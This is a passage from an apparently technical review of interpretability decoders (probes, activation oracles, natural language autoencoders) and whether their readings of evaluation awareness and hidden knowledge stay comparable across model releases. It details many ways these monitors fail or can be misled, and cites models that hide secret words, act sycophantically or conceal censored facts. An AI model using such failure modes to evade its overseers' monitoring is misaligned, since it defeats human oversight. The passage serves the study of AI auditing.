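Klein tested what the probes responded to with edited texts in which only the nuisance should have changed, such as biographies with the names and pronouns swapped. Two language models judged each pair of original and edited texts, and only pairs that both accepted counted. They accepted 93% of 1,561 gender edits but 41% of 210 food edits. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

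The ranges below cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen2.5-7B / Gemma-2-9B) | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
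| Sentiment and negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

A value of 0.83 means that rewriting only the food sentence moves the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. On reviews where the verdicts on food and service differed, the top Qwen probes had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, so some did worse than guessing. These probes closely resembled decoder B.

Accuracy did not indicate, even roughly, which probes had this problem. Its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target did not help either, since all the top restaurant probes responded strongly to edits of the service sentence, regardless of how they responded to changes in the food.

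The training data mattered most. In natural reviews, first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative ones, while negation is twice as common in negative ones. But when Klein made both agree with the target 90% of the time, the probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, most of the systematic effect disappeared. Choosing probes by their AUROC on cases where target and nuisance disagreed also helped in the sensitive settings, and lowered overall AUROC by an average of at most 0.012.

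An auditor who retrains a decoder for every release probably faces the same risk, because a different mix of training examples can contain different correlations. Nobody has repeated the experiment with language-model decoders, which could be better or worse than linear probes at distinguishing two correlated properties.

### Answering from the text

Decoders have additional sources of error because they are language models themselves. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure of evaluation awareness to 50 ordinary coding transcripts. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA had most likely picked up the topic of the conversation rather than evaluation awareness in the model.

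The more general problem is text inversion, in which a decoder reconstructs the target model's input text from the activation and bases its answers on that text alone. If an auditor gives two releases the same 200 scenarios, the decoder's answers may then stay much the same even if the new release interprets the scenarios very differently. If the new release keeps less of the wording at the layer the decoder reads, the readings may also fall even though the model is as suspicious as before. Both possibilities are inferences from how text inversion works, and no study has measured them across releases.

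*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether decoders provide any information that the text doesn't. It used six sets of factual questions from earlier decoder studies, about things such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder trained with the LatentQA method of Pan and colleagues answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the same Llama model when given only the plain text. On Ministral-8B, text alone scored 68% and the decoder scored 61%.

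They then trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from activations, and gave ordinary Llama the questions along with the rebuilt text. Llama scored 82% on currencies, against 79% for the decoder, and 76% on sports, against 84%. The activations therefore contained enough of the input text for the decoder to have answered from it. But the decoder could also have reached the same score by reading the target model's own associations between countries and currencies.

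One remedy is to stop reading scores on their own. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation it predicts) with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tried this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, a task where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. After a change in the data, $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the model was recovering about as much of the available information as before. The probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest a damaged representation, but the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. Garg also revisited four well-known studies of what language models represent,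 using the input text as the floor. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

The same calculation can reveal a difference between two releases on which a decoder is equally accurate. Suppose the decoder is 90% accurate on both, the ceiling is 100%, and predictions from the text alone are 60% accurate on the old release and 85% on the new one. The decoder then closes 75% of the gap between the text-only floor and the ceiling on the old release, but only a third of it on the new one. The floor can differ even when the prompts are identical because the right answers depend on each release's beliefs, and the new release's beliefs may follow the wording more closely.

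### Answering from the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder may also answer from what it knows about the world. To separate this from the target's knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and used decoders that had never seen the biographies. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes of each person's name, and the LatentQA-style decoder identified the person's country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and with made-up countries it was never right. In the shuffled case, the decoders did better when scored against the original facts, which the target had never learned, so they had presumably been guessing from the names.

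The researchers also taught the invented facts to the decoder instead of the target, so a faithful decoder would have had nothing to report. Its accuracy ranged from 12% for countries to 45% for favourite foods. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But only the decoder had learned what those possible answers were, so even the lucky guesses relied on its own knowledge.

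This matters when an auditor builds each new decoder from the release whose activations it will read. A newer release was probably trained on more text about AI evaluations, and a decoder that starts as a copy of it inherits that training. If the new decoder's descriptions mention tests more often, the decoder may simply have become better at recognising them. This is also an inference, but it follows the same pattern as the invented biographies.

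### The case against released oracles, and the replies

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, ran the public AOs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks where guessing the text doesn't help. In one, on sycophancy (changing an answer to suit the user), the target model switched to the user's preferred option and justified it in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish these cases from honest ones.

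In another test, the target worked on logic and maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary piece of information. The researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in solutions to both complete and incomplete problems, and gave the oracle the activations from each. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

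The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that another model could infer from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. When the oracle's answer changed correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword that came just before the activations the oracle had received.

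The censorship experiment shows the decoder using its own knowledge. Some Chinese models have learned about events such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown but lie about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle for Qwen3 starts as a copy of Qwen3, so it has the same knowledge. When it describes what the model is hiding, the information could have come from the model's activations or from the oracle itself. In some cases, the oracle revealed more when it received no activations. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every oracle evaluation include this no-activation check and tasks that text inversion can't solve. They did find some signal on tasks closer to the oracles' training, such as detecting subtle steering before it showed in the model's output.

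*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes the original AO paper's lead author, partly answers this. It attributes the poor sycophancy result largely to the oracles' habit of answering "No". On the team's own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, so its scores contained the information but the cut-off was wrong. That is a good reason to distrust raw accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had also computed an AUROC, which was 0.60. They used only 20 prompts, which is too few to distinguish 0.60 from either 0.5 or 0.83.

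On backtracking, Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received activations from only the last token and 2.10 when it received them from the last 50. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B with the full text, but the oracle had special training and Qwen3-8B did not. The researchers mention an early run in which a model given the same kind of training, with text in place of activations, did about as well as the oracle, though they do not regard that run as strong evidence. A careful repeat would be useful because it would measure the floor directly.

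The best evidence that decoders read more than text comes from tasks where the text doesn't contain the answer. In the Taboo game, Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also ran the invented-biographies test with shuffled facts. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle had trained only on the original model, so neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge could supply the facts. On open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. So the near-zero results of Li and colleagues don't hold for every decoder.

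These successes show that an oracle can read a fact from activations when it has no easier way to get the answer. They are weaker evidence about ordinary audits, where the prompt may be full of hints about a test from which the oracle could infer the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's writer, and the period of a book. Under nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when both were given only the text. A test that rules out simple reading of the text for one model may therefore not rule it out for a more capable one, and successive releases usually become more capable.

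### Reconstruction scores have the same weakness

An NLA is trained to reconstruct activations, and quoting the text is a good way to do that, because the activation comes from running that text through the model and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's lower layers. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, so by that comparison it could have achieved most of its score by copying 12 tokens. Its descriptions did quote about 11 consecutive tokens on average, compared with about 3 for the standard NLA.

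Longer training improved the reconstructions from the researchers' NLAs but eventually made the descriptions less informative about maths methods and book periods. Averaged across 12 training runs of 500 steps each, scores on every test improved in the first 100 steps. After that, scores on those two topics declined, while the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and artificially injected concepts. Scores stayed flat for the ages of bloggers and for whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. The researchers suggest that descriptions may lose details that contribute little to reconstruction and gain details that contribute more.

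If a developer trains the NLA for a new release longer than the NLA for the old one, the new NLA may have a higher FVE but mention some things less often and others more often. Nobody has established whether suspicion of being tested is one of the things mentioned less with longer training. Mentions may not change steadily during training, either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a model with a planted motive, mentions of that motive rose overall but spiked about halfway through. They could not explain the spike, which may be noise in their word matching.

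Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without being right about what the activation does. They imagine an NLA that describes a state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, someone could replace the claim about softening bad news with a false one without lowering the score. In Denamganaï's swapped-words thought experiment, the verbalizer and reconstructor needed a private code. Here they don't need one, because the false claim doesn't affect the reconstruction.

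The experimental evidence partly supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims harmed it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related subject harmed it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right region of activation space, and rewards truth only because true claims tend to be close to that region. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, which is hard to explain if reconstruction strongly favoured truth. However, all the claims in this experiment were about the input text, so it tells us little about the claims in dispute, such as "the model suspects a test".

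Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that reconstruction is completely insensitive to a description's claims about the model's thinking. They concede that changing such a claim can change the reconstruction. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer a poem towards a new rhyme. A high FVE is better seen as weak evidence for these claims.

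Šekrst and Geld are more persuasive on evaluation awareness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the NLA's measure of awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would behave identically. Their objection works against this experiment, but less well against another in which Fraser-Taliente's team left the prompts alone and added a steering vector to the model's activations. The team had built the vector by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched control, and adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried. The prompts' appearance can't explain that increase, but the model might still represent the idea of testing without believing that it is being tested.

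A description can identify a state without explaining it, which allows construct drift between two releases. One NLA might describe a state as "suspects a test" and its successor might describe it as "recognises a benchmark format". If their reconstructors recover the state equally well from these phrases, the two FVEs will be equal, but the auditor's count of suspicious transcripts will fall.

### Opposite shifts cancel in an average

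Averaging over items adds another way to miss a change. If item $i$ shifts by $d_i$ between two conditions, the average of $n$ items shifts by

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

which is zero whenever the rises and falls balance. Suppose a new decoder's readings rise by 0.20 on 100 coding scenarios and fall by 0.20 on 100 chat scenarios, while the target model's suspicion stays the same. The overall average doesn't move. If the auditor later uses 150 coding scenarios and 50 chat scenarios, the same decoder will show a rise of 0.10 over the old one.

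Klein found this kind of cancellation. For service-sentiment probes trained on uncorrelated data, changing the food sentiment shifted scores by a median of 0.07 when rises and falls could offset each other, and 0.25 when the direction of each shift was ignored. Some of the 0.25 is noise, since even replacing neutral words with synonyms moved scores by 0.06, though those edits were also smaller.

Equal average accuracy can also hide differences between tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the decoder and plain text both averaged 64%, but the decoder was 8 points better on athletes' sports, 7 points better on their positions, and 13 points worse on which country a food comes from.

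Average accuracy can also hide a change that affects only one concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that stopped reporting one concept, although it was still present in their internal activations. For an oracle with a blind spot for "book", undoing the fine-tuning in one block of middle layers raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.24 to about 0.44. If an oracle had a similar blind spot for the concept of evaluations, its average accuracy on a benchmark of 100 equally weighted concepts would fall by at most one percentage point, and a slight improvement on the other 99 would offset that drop.

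## Changing the base model

A new model version can be anything from a lightly fine-tuned copy to a release with entirely new weights. Researchers have mostly tested decoders on light fine-tunes, so there is less evidence about larger changes.

### Light fine-tunes

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied, without retraining, the four NLAs released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to fine-tuned copies of the models those NLAs were made for. Each model had 20 copies trained for the Taboo game, each hiding a different word. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also used three copies trained to give harmful advice, one trained to chat in a more human tone, and Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developer had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens of code-heavy text.

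To measure how far a fine-tune had moved the model's activations, they defined the activation shift:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{ft}},\, h_{\text{orig}})}{\sigma^2}$$

The two activations come from the fine-tuned and the original model at the same prompt, token position and layer. MSE is the mean squared difference between them after scaling both to the same length. The denominator $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance between the original model's activations on neutral prompts and their mean. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning did not change the activation's direction. A shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as a neutral prompt's activation usually lies from the mean.

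The researchers also measured the change in FVE from the original to the copy. They divided by the original model's $\sigma^2$ in both cases, which removes one of the usual problems with comparing FVE between models. They used ten neutral prompts (plain sentences about trains, gardens and so on) and ten in-domain prompts, which for the Taboo copies were attempts to extract the secret word. The results for the Taboo copies were:

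| Model | In-domain prompts: median shift | In-domain prompts: mean change in FVE | Neutral prompts: median shift | Neutral prompts: mean change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

All 20 Qwen copies improved on both neutral and in-domain prompts. Of the 40 Gemma copies, 38 improved significantly on neutral prompts, and none got significantly worse on in-domain ones. Every Llama copy got worse, with FVE falling by 0.24 to 0.39 on in-domain prompts. Their FVE was still comparable to that of the original Qwen model, because the NLAs for larger models had started from a higher FVE.

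The harmful-advice and human-tone copies showed no significant change. On Qwen2.5-Coder, reconstruction got so much worse that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the NLA unusable. Qwen2.5-Coder is the only heavily retrained model in the study, so we don't know how much retraining, between a light adapter and 5.5 trillion tokens, it takes for the NLA to stop working.

A larger shift did not always mean a larger loss. Gemma-3-27B, for example, had a considerable in-domain shift but lost little. Across individual activations, FVE fell by 0.28 per unit of shift on Llama and by 0.08 to 0.10 on the Gemma models, but was unrelated to shift on Qwen. The researchers suggest measuring the shift as a low-compute check before reusing an NLA on a new fine-tune. This is sensible because the check doesn't require running the NLA, but the acceptable amount of shift evidently differs from model to model.

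### Why a stable FVE does not show stable meaning

The Qwen result is odd. It isn't obvious why an NLA should reconstruct activations from models it never trained on better than activations from its own. One possibility, which nobody has tested, is that the Taboo copies' activations vary less and are therefore easier to approximate. Suppose the original model's spread is 0.50 and the NLA leaves an error of 0.20, for an FVE of 0.60. On the copy the error is 0.15, so with the same denominator the FVE rises to 0.70. But if the copy's own spread is only 0.30, the NLA explains just half of the variation within the copy (1 − 0.15/0.30 = 0.50), which is less than before. (These numbers are invented.)

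FVE also cannot settle the matter for a more basic reason, which is that it averages over a set of activations without regard to which prompt produced each one. Suppose a new release swapped the activations of test-like and ordinary prompts. With equal numbers of both, a reused NLA would receive the same set of activations as before and get the same FVE, but its description of every prompt would be wrong. The swap here is in the target model and the NLA is unchanged, whereas in Denamganaï's thought experiment the NLA swapped the words. No real fine-tune would do anything so drastic, but FVE would also fail to detect smaller changes of the same kind.

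A lower FVE doesn't show that the descriptions have lost their meaning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test on 12 Taboo copies of the same four models. Each model had one copy hiding the word "moon", one hiding "ship" and one hiding "snow". The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words, and all three copies of a model processed the same text up to the end of the user's message. At those positions, the unchanged NLAs named a copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the model, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, where Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the largest loss of FVE, the figures were 13.5% and 0.3%.

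A decoder that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer for all three copies, so this is good evidence that the NLAs read something fine-tuning put into the activations. It doesn't put the copies on a common scale, though. On Gemma-3-27B, the NLA named "snow" at 34% of positions in the copy that hid "snow", but named "ship" at only 19% in the copy that hid "ship". The "snow" copy may represent its secret more strongly, or the NLA may simply produce the word "snow" more readily. The gap between models also depends on which positions an auditor checks. In the user's message, the NLA for Gemma-3-27B named the secret 24% of the time and the one for Llama 21%, a gap of 3 points. In the model's reply, the figures were 28% and 15%, a gap of 13 points.

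Another experiment showed a related problem. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's and had the NLA describe the difference, which ideally contains only what fine-tuning changed. For most copies, the descriptions revealed the secret word. The researchers also counted how often each copy's descriptions mentioned the other copies' secret words. This was rare for most words, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", came up for nearly every copy. On Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for copies with a different secret word.

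The high success rate for the copy that really hid "book" therefore meant very little. Even if the NLA had named "book" every time for that copy, a mention would be only 2.5 times as likely when the secret was "book" as when it wasn't. A mention of a book is thus much weaker evidence than a mention of the moon, and an auditor with only one fine-tuned copy could not discover this. The researchers recommend comparing a description with those of other fine-tunes before interpreting it. Their evidence comes from differences between activations, a kind of input the NLAs had never trained on. Single activations may produce fewer false mentions, as the very low rates for "moon", "ship" and "snow" suggest.

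### Successors from the same pre-trained model

Developers usually make several models from one pre-trained model by training it much further in different ways. Apart from the failure on Qwen2.5-Coder, the best evidence about these models comes from linear probes, which are simpler than decoders and easier to analyse.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four pre-trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its model. These were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which here means training on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests (such as how to kill a Python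 process) share alarming words with unsafe ones (such as how to kill a person).

For each model, Tsatsos defined the safety direction as the average activation over unsafe prompts minus the average over safe ones. The successors' safety directions differed from those of the pre-trained models by 17° to 35°. Yet the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values between 0.88 and 0.93. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts not used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

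A probe can still work after a rotation because its score, $w \cdot x + b$, changes only when the activation $x$ moves along $w$. The probe learns $w$ and $b$ in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equally large, round clouds, a rotation by $\theta$ reduces the distance between them along the probe's direction to $\cos\theta$ of what it was. At 30° that leaves 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that this calculation predicts. Tsatsos treats this finding as exploratory but notes that it would make sense if part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

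The rotation may be harmless. Tsatsos built 38 more directions in the same way from properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated these by similar amounts. Distillation therefore seems to have rearranged the activations in general, rather than the representation of harm in particular, and the old probe could still find that representation.

The other interpretation is that the meaning drifted and the test couldn't detect it. Every model got the same labels, which record what a well-calibrated assistant should refuse. A high AUROC shows that a successor still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but it might do so for a different reason. On OR-Bench, a classifier that saw only the text came within 0.03 of the probe for Llama-3.1-8B. If a probe largely responds to wording, it will keep working on another model that processes the same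 words.

As Klein's proof showed, even a perfect AUROC does not establish what else affects the scores, and adding a constant to all of them would not change it. Tsatsos reports results that suggest a similar shift. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the pre-trained models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Yet their AUROC on OR-Bench barely changed for three of the four models and rose by 0.04 for the other. The distilled models may represent these prompts as more harmful, or the scores may just have moved upwards. The study has no measurement that could distinguish the two.

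I think the harmless interpretation is well supported for ranking prompts within one release, although the study covers only one distillation recipe and two model families. But the flagging results are a serious warning about comparing rates between releases, as the auditor in the running example wants to do.

Decoders may also be more vulnerable to rotation than probes. A probe's output doesn't change when the activation moves perpendicular to $w$, but a decoder receives the entire activation. Movement that has no effect on a harm probe could therefore push the activation towards a region that the decoder learned to describe in different words. This is an inference from how the two tools work, but it would be easy to test by running an old decoder on the same successors and comparing its descriptions prompt by prompt.

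Some successors' activations change much less. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also compared the original models with versions that other researchers had trained from them using only reinforcement learning. These versions' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. An auditor therefore learns very little about how much to worry from knowing only that a model is a new version.

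### A frozen probe on models with changed beliefs

Tsatsos had no independent evidence about whether the models' view of the prompts had changed, but Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) did in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They studied synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Training a finished chat model directly in this way also made it start treating unrelated fictional things as real. Their alternative, grafting, trains the pre-trained model instead and then adds the resulting weight change to the chat model.

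To track the side effect inside the model, they trained probes on the unmodified model to distinguish true from false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They then applied the frozen probes to the fine-tuned models, first on the same kinds of statement and then on statements about whether particular people, companies and objects exist. The table shows the AUROCs for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four fine-tunes.

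| Version of Qwen3-14B | True or false statements | Real or fictional entities |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Grafted | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Trained directly | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Nutter and colleagues used the true-or-false scores to check that the frozen probes still worked. They clearly did on the plain statements, though with chat formatting the score after direct training fell further, from 0.98 to 0.90. An auditor who ran only the plain check would have concluded that the probes still worked and missed how much their readings on the entities had changed. A check on one kind of item may not cover another, even when both seem to be about truth.

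In this case the model itself had changed too. When the researchers asked the directly trained Qwen3-14B whether Harry Potter was real, it gave "real" a probability of 55%, up from 1%. But the probe readings and the model's answers differ on which entities changed. In the answers, made-up entities became more believable. In the probe readings, made-up entities hardly moved (from 45% to 50% real) and real ones became less believable (from 76% to 60%). The two would match if fine-tuning had also lowered every probe reading by 16 points, because correcting for that drop leaves real entities unchanged and raises made-up ones by 21 points. The probe readings can't show whether this happened, so the identification problem described for releases A and B also occurs in real data.

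The Llama-3.3-70B results show that AUROC can reveal little about a change of scale. After direct training, the gap between the probes' average readings for real and made-up entities shrank from 28.6 points to 11.1, but the AUROC for separating real entities from both kinds of fiction fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The probes still put the entities in nearly the same order, but the same difference in belief apparently produced a much smaller difference in the reading, which in the linear model would mean that the loading had changed. Llama's beliefs may also have moved closer together, and its answers suggest that this explains at least part of the smaller gap.

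### Other model families

Comparing models from different developers is harder still. The decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* can decode activations from several model families because each target model and layer has its own adapter. In the first stage of training, the decoder is frozen while the adapter learns to turn an activation into artificial tokens from which the decoder can reproduce the target model's input text. In the second stage, the adapter and a small set of added weights in the decoder are trained together to answer questions about that text.

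The researchers then tried a method that takes less compute to add another target model. They froze everything on the decoder's side, including the added weights, and trained only a new adapter. This comes closer than any other method here to using one instrument on two model families, since the part that generates the words stays the same.

The researchers scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama decoder scored 0.379 (self-decoding), and a Qwen3-4B decoder with full training scored 0.369 (cross-decoding). When the Qwen decoder's side was trained on Qwen's activations and then frozen, the score was 0.346. In the opposite direction, freezing did not lower the score: Qwen3-4B's activations scored 0.347 with weights learned from Llama's activations and 0.344 with full training on their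 own. The researchers conclude that self-decoding and cross-decoding are largely comparable.

Changing the decoder affected the scores more than changing the target did. With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, the scores for four targets from the Llama, Gemma and Yi families ranged from 0.354 to 0.377. For the same Llama activations, replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter decoder with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the score from 0.323 to 0.388. Someone who compared two families through two different decoders could easily mistake a difference between the decoders for a difference between the families.

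Even with a shared decoder, similar scores don't show that the readings mean the same thing. The reference answers came from another language model that had read the original passage, so training rewards each adapter for making its target's activations produce what the passage says. If two target models represent the passage differently, the adapters learn to remove as much of that difference as they can. This is useful for reading out the content of a text, but an auditor may ask about a state such as suspicion, which isn't in the text. Nothing in the training determines how an adapter should translate such a state, so one adapter might render a weak suspicion as "wary" and another might drop it. This is an inference from the training method, as the study did not test such states.

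The decoder's biases can also create agreement between models. When the researchers removed the activation but kept the fine-tuned decoder, it still did substantially better on classification-style questions than it had before fine-tuning. It remained much weaker on facts and summaries, which it couldn't guess. An auditor's question about whether a model suspects it is being tested is closer to the classification questions, so the same decoder could give similar answers for two model families partly because it is guessing for both.

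### Retraining the decoder

Training a new decoder on the new model changes the target and the instrument together, and the new instrument isn't necessarily better.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this with copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. The researchers trained one oracle on the original model's activations and others on the copies' activations, using the same questions and training procedure. For copies trained only on the Taboo game, in which the model gives hints about its word without saying it, the oracle trained on the original model unexpectedly read the copies better than the oracles trained on copies did.

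| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on any Taboo copy made the oracle worse, and training on a copy with the same secret made it much worse. On copies trained to refuse requests for the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

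The blind spot came from the oracle, not from the model it was reading. The researchers made a copy of the model that hid both "leaf" and "moon" and recorded its activations while it gave hints. From these activations, the oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.06 and "moon" 0.32. The oracle trained on a copy that hid only "leaf" gave them 0.01 and 0.24. The oracle trained on a copy that hid only "moon" did about as well as the first oracle on "leaf" (0.07) but gave "moon" only 0.14.

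The oracle likely learned to disregard the secret word because the word was in the background of every training activation, while the training questions were about other things. If so, the same could happen in an audit. If a new release's activations encoded suspicion of being tested in almost every context, a decoder trained on them might learn to treat that suspicion as background and stop mentioning it. The auditor would then count fewer mentions of suspicion even though suspicion had become more common.

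Similarly, if every activation in a new release contains the same added component, an NLA's retrained reconstructor can learn to add that component itself, regardless of the description. Training then doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. This follows from the reconstruction loss, but nobody has demonstrated it for a state like suspicion. Mentions of the planted motive rose overall in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA, which suggests that the effect isn't inevitable.

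The oracles with blind spots also remained confident. In one condition, where the researchers had controlled what the model wrote, the oracle trained on a "moon" copy gave its top answer an average probability of 0.85 and gave "moon" 0.00. The original oracle was less confident in its top answer (0.76) and gave "moon" 0.31, so an auditor could not have identified the worse oracle from its confidence.

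Retraining can also change a decoder's vocabulary in ways that depend on the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two of the NLAs further on differences between activations and rewarded them for naming the secret word. On copies not used in training, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the word 26 percentage points more often, and the one for Gemma-3-12B named it 4 points more often. But words about concealment in general, such as "hint" and "secret", became 9 points less common with the Qwen NLA and 9 points more common with the Gemma one. A measure of whether a model was hiding something that relied on those words would therefore have fallen for Qwen and risen for Gemma after the same retraining.

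Changing a single training setting could have an even larger effect. When the researchers halved the reward for naming the word, then after the first pass through the data the Qwen NLA used concealment words nearly 100% of the time at almost all positions. They conclude that it had begun to describe the Taboo game regardless of its input.

The order of training also matters. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports that when a decoder trained on classification and summary questions was trained further on factual ones, its BERTScore on the original questions fell from 0.31 to 0.20. Training on all the questions together prevented this. A developer who keeps updating one decoder across releases to preserve continuity could therefore make it worse at the questions it learned earlier.

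### Two models and two decoders

An auditor who has retrained the decoder can use both the old and new decoders on both models, which gives four possible readings. In the running example, the old decoder gave 10% on the old model, and the new decoder gave 25% on the new model. Suppose the auditor also takes the other two readings (the numbers are again invented).

| | Old decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
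| Old model | 10% | 16% |
| New model | 18% | 25% |

The top row is the cleanest comparison. Both decoders read the same activations from the same model, so the 6-point difference comes entirely from the decoders. The auditor can also compare the decoders' results scenario by scenario, so that rises and falls don't cancel out. The top row can't show which decoder is right. The new decoder is also reading a model it didn't train on, so it may perform differently here than on the one it trained on.

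The left column keeps the decoder constant and changes the model. The 8-point difference combines any change in the model's suspicion with any change in how the model encodes suspicion, and the old decoder may also be misreading unfamiliar activations. The right column has the same ambiguity, except that the old model is the unfamiliar one. In the bottom row both decoders read the new model, so the 7-point difference again comes only from the decoders. A developer who retrains the decoder for each release and publishes one figure each time is reporting the change from 10% to 25%, which combines all of these effects.

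The four cells also show whether the decoders agree about the size of the change. The difference between the two columns' changes is

$$(25 - 16) - (18 - 10) = 1$$

so here they nearly agree, and a constant offset between the decoders would account for most of what separates them. A large value would mean that the effect of changing the decoder depends on the model. This could happen without any change in suspicion. Suppose both models suspect a test in 30% of scenarios, and each decoder detects 80% of these cases on its own model but only 50% on the other one.

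| | Old decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 24% | 15% |
| New model | 15% | 24% |

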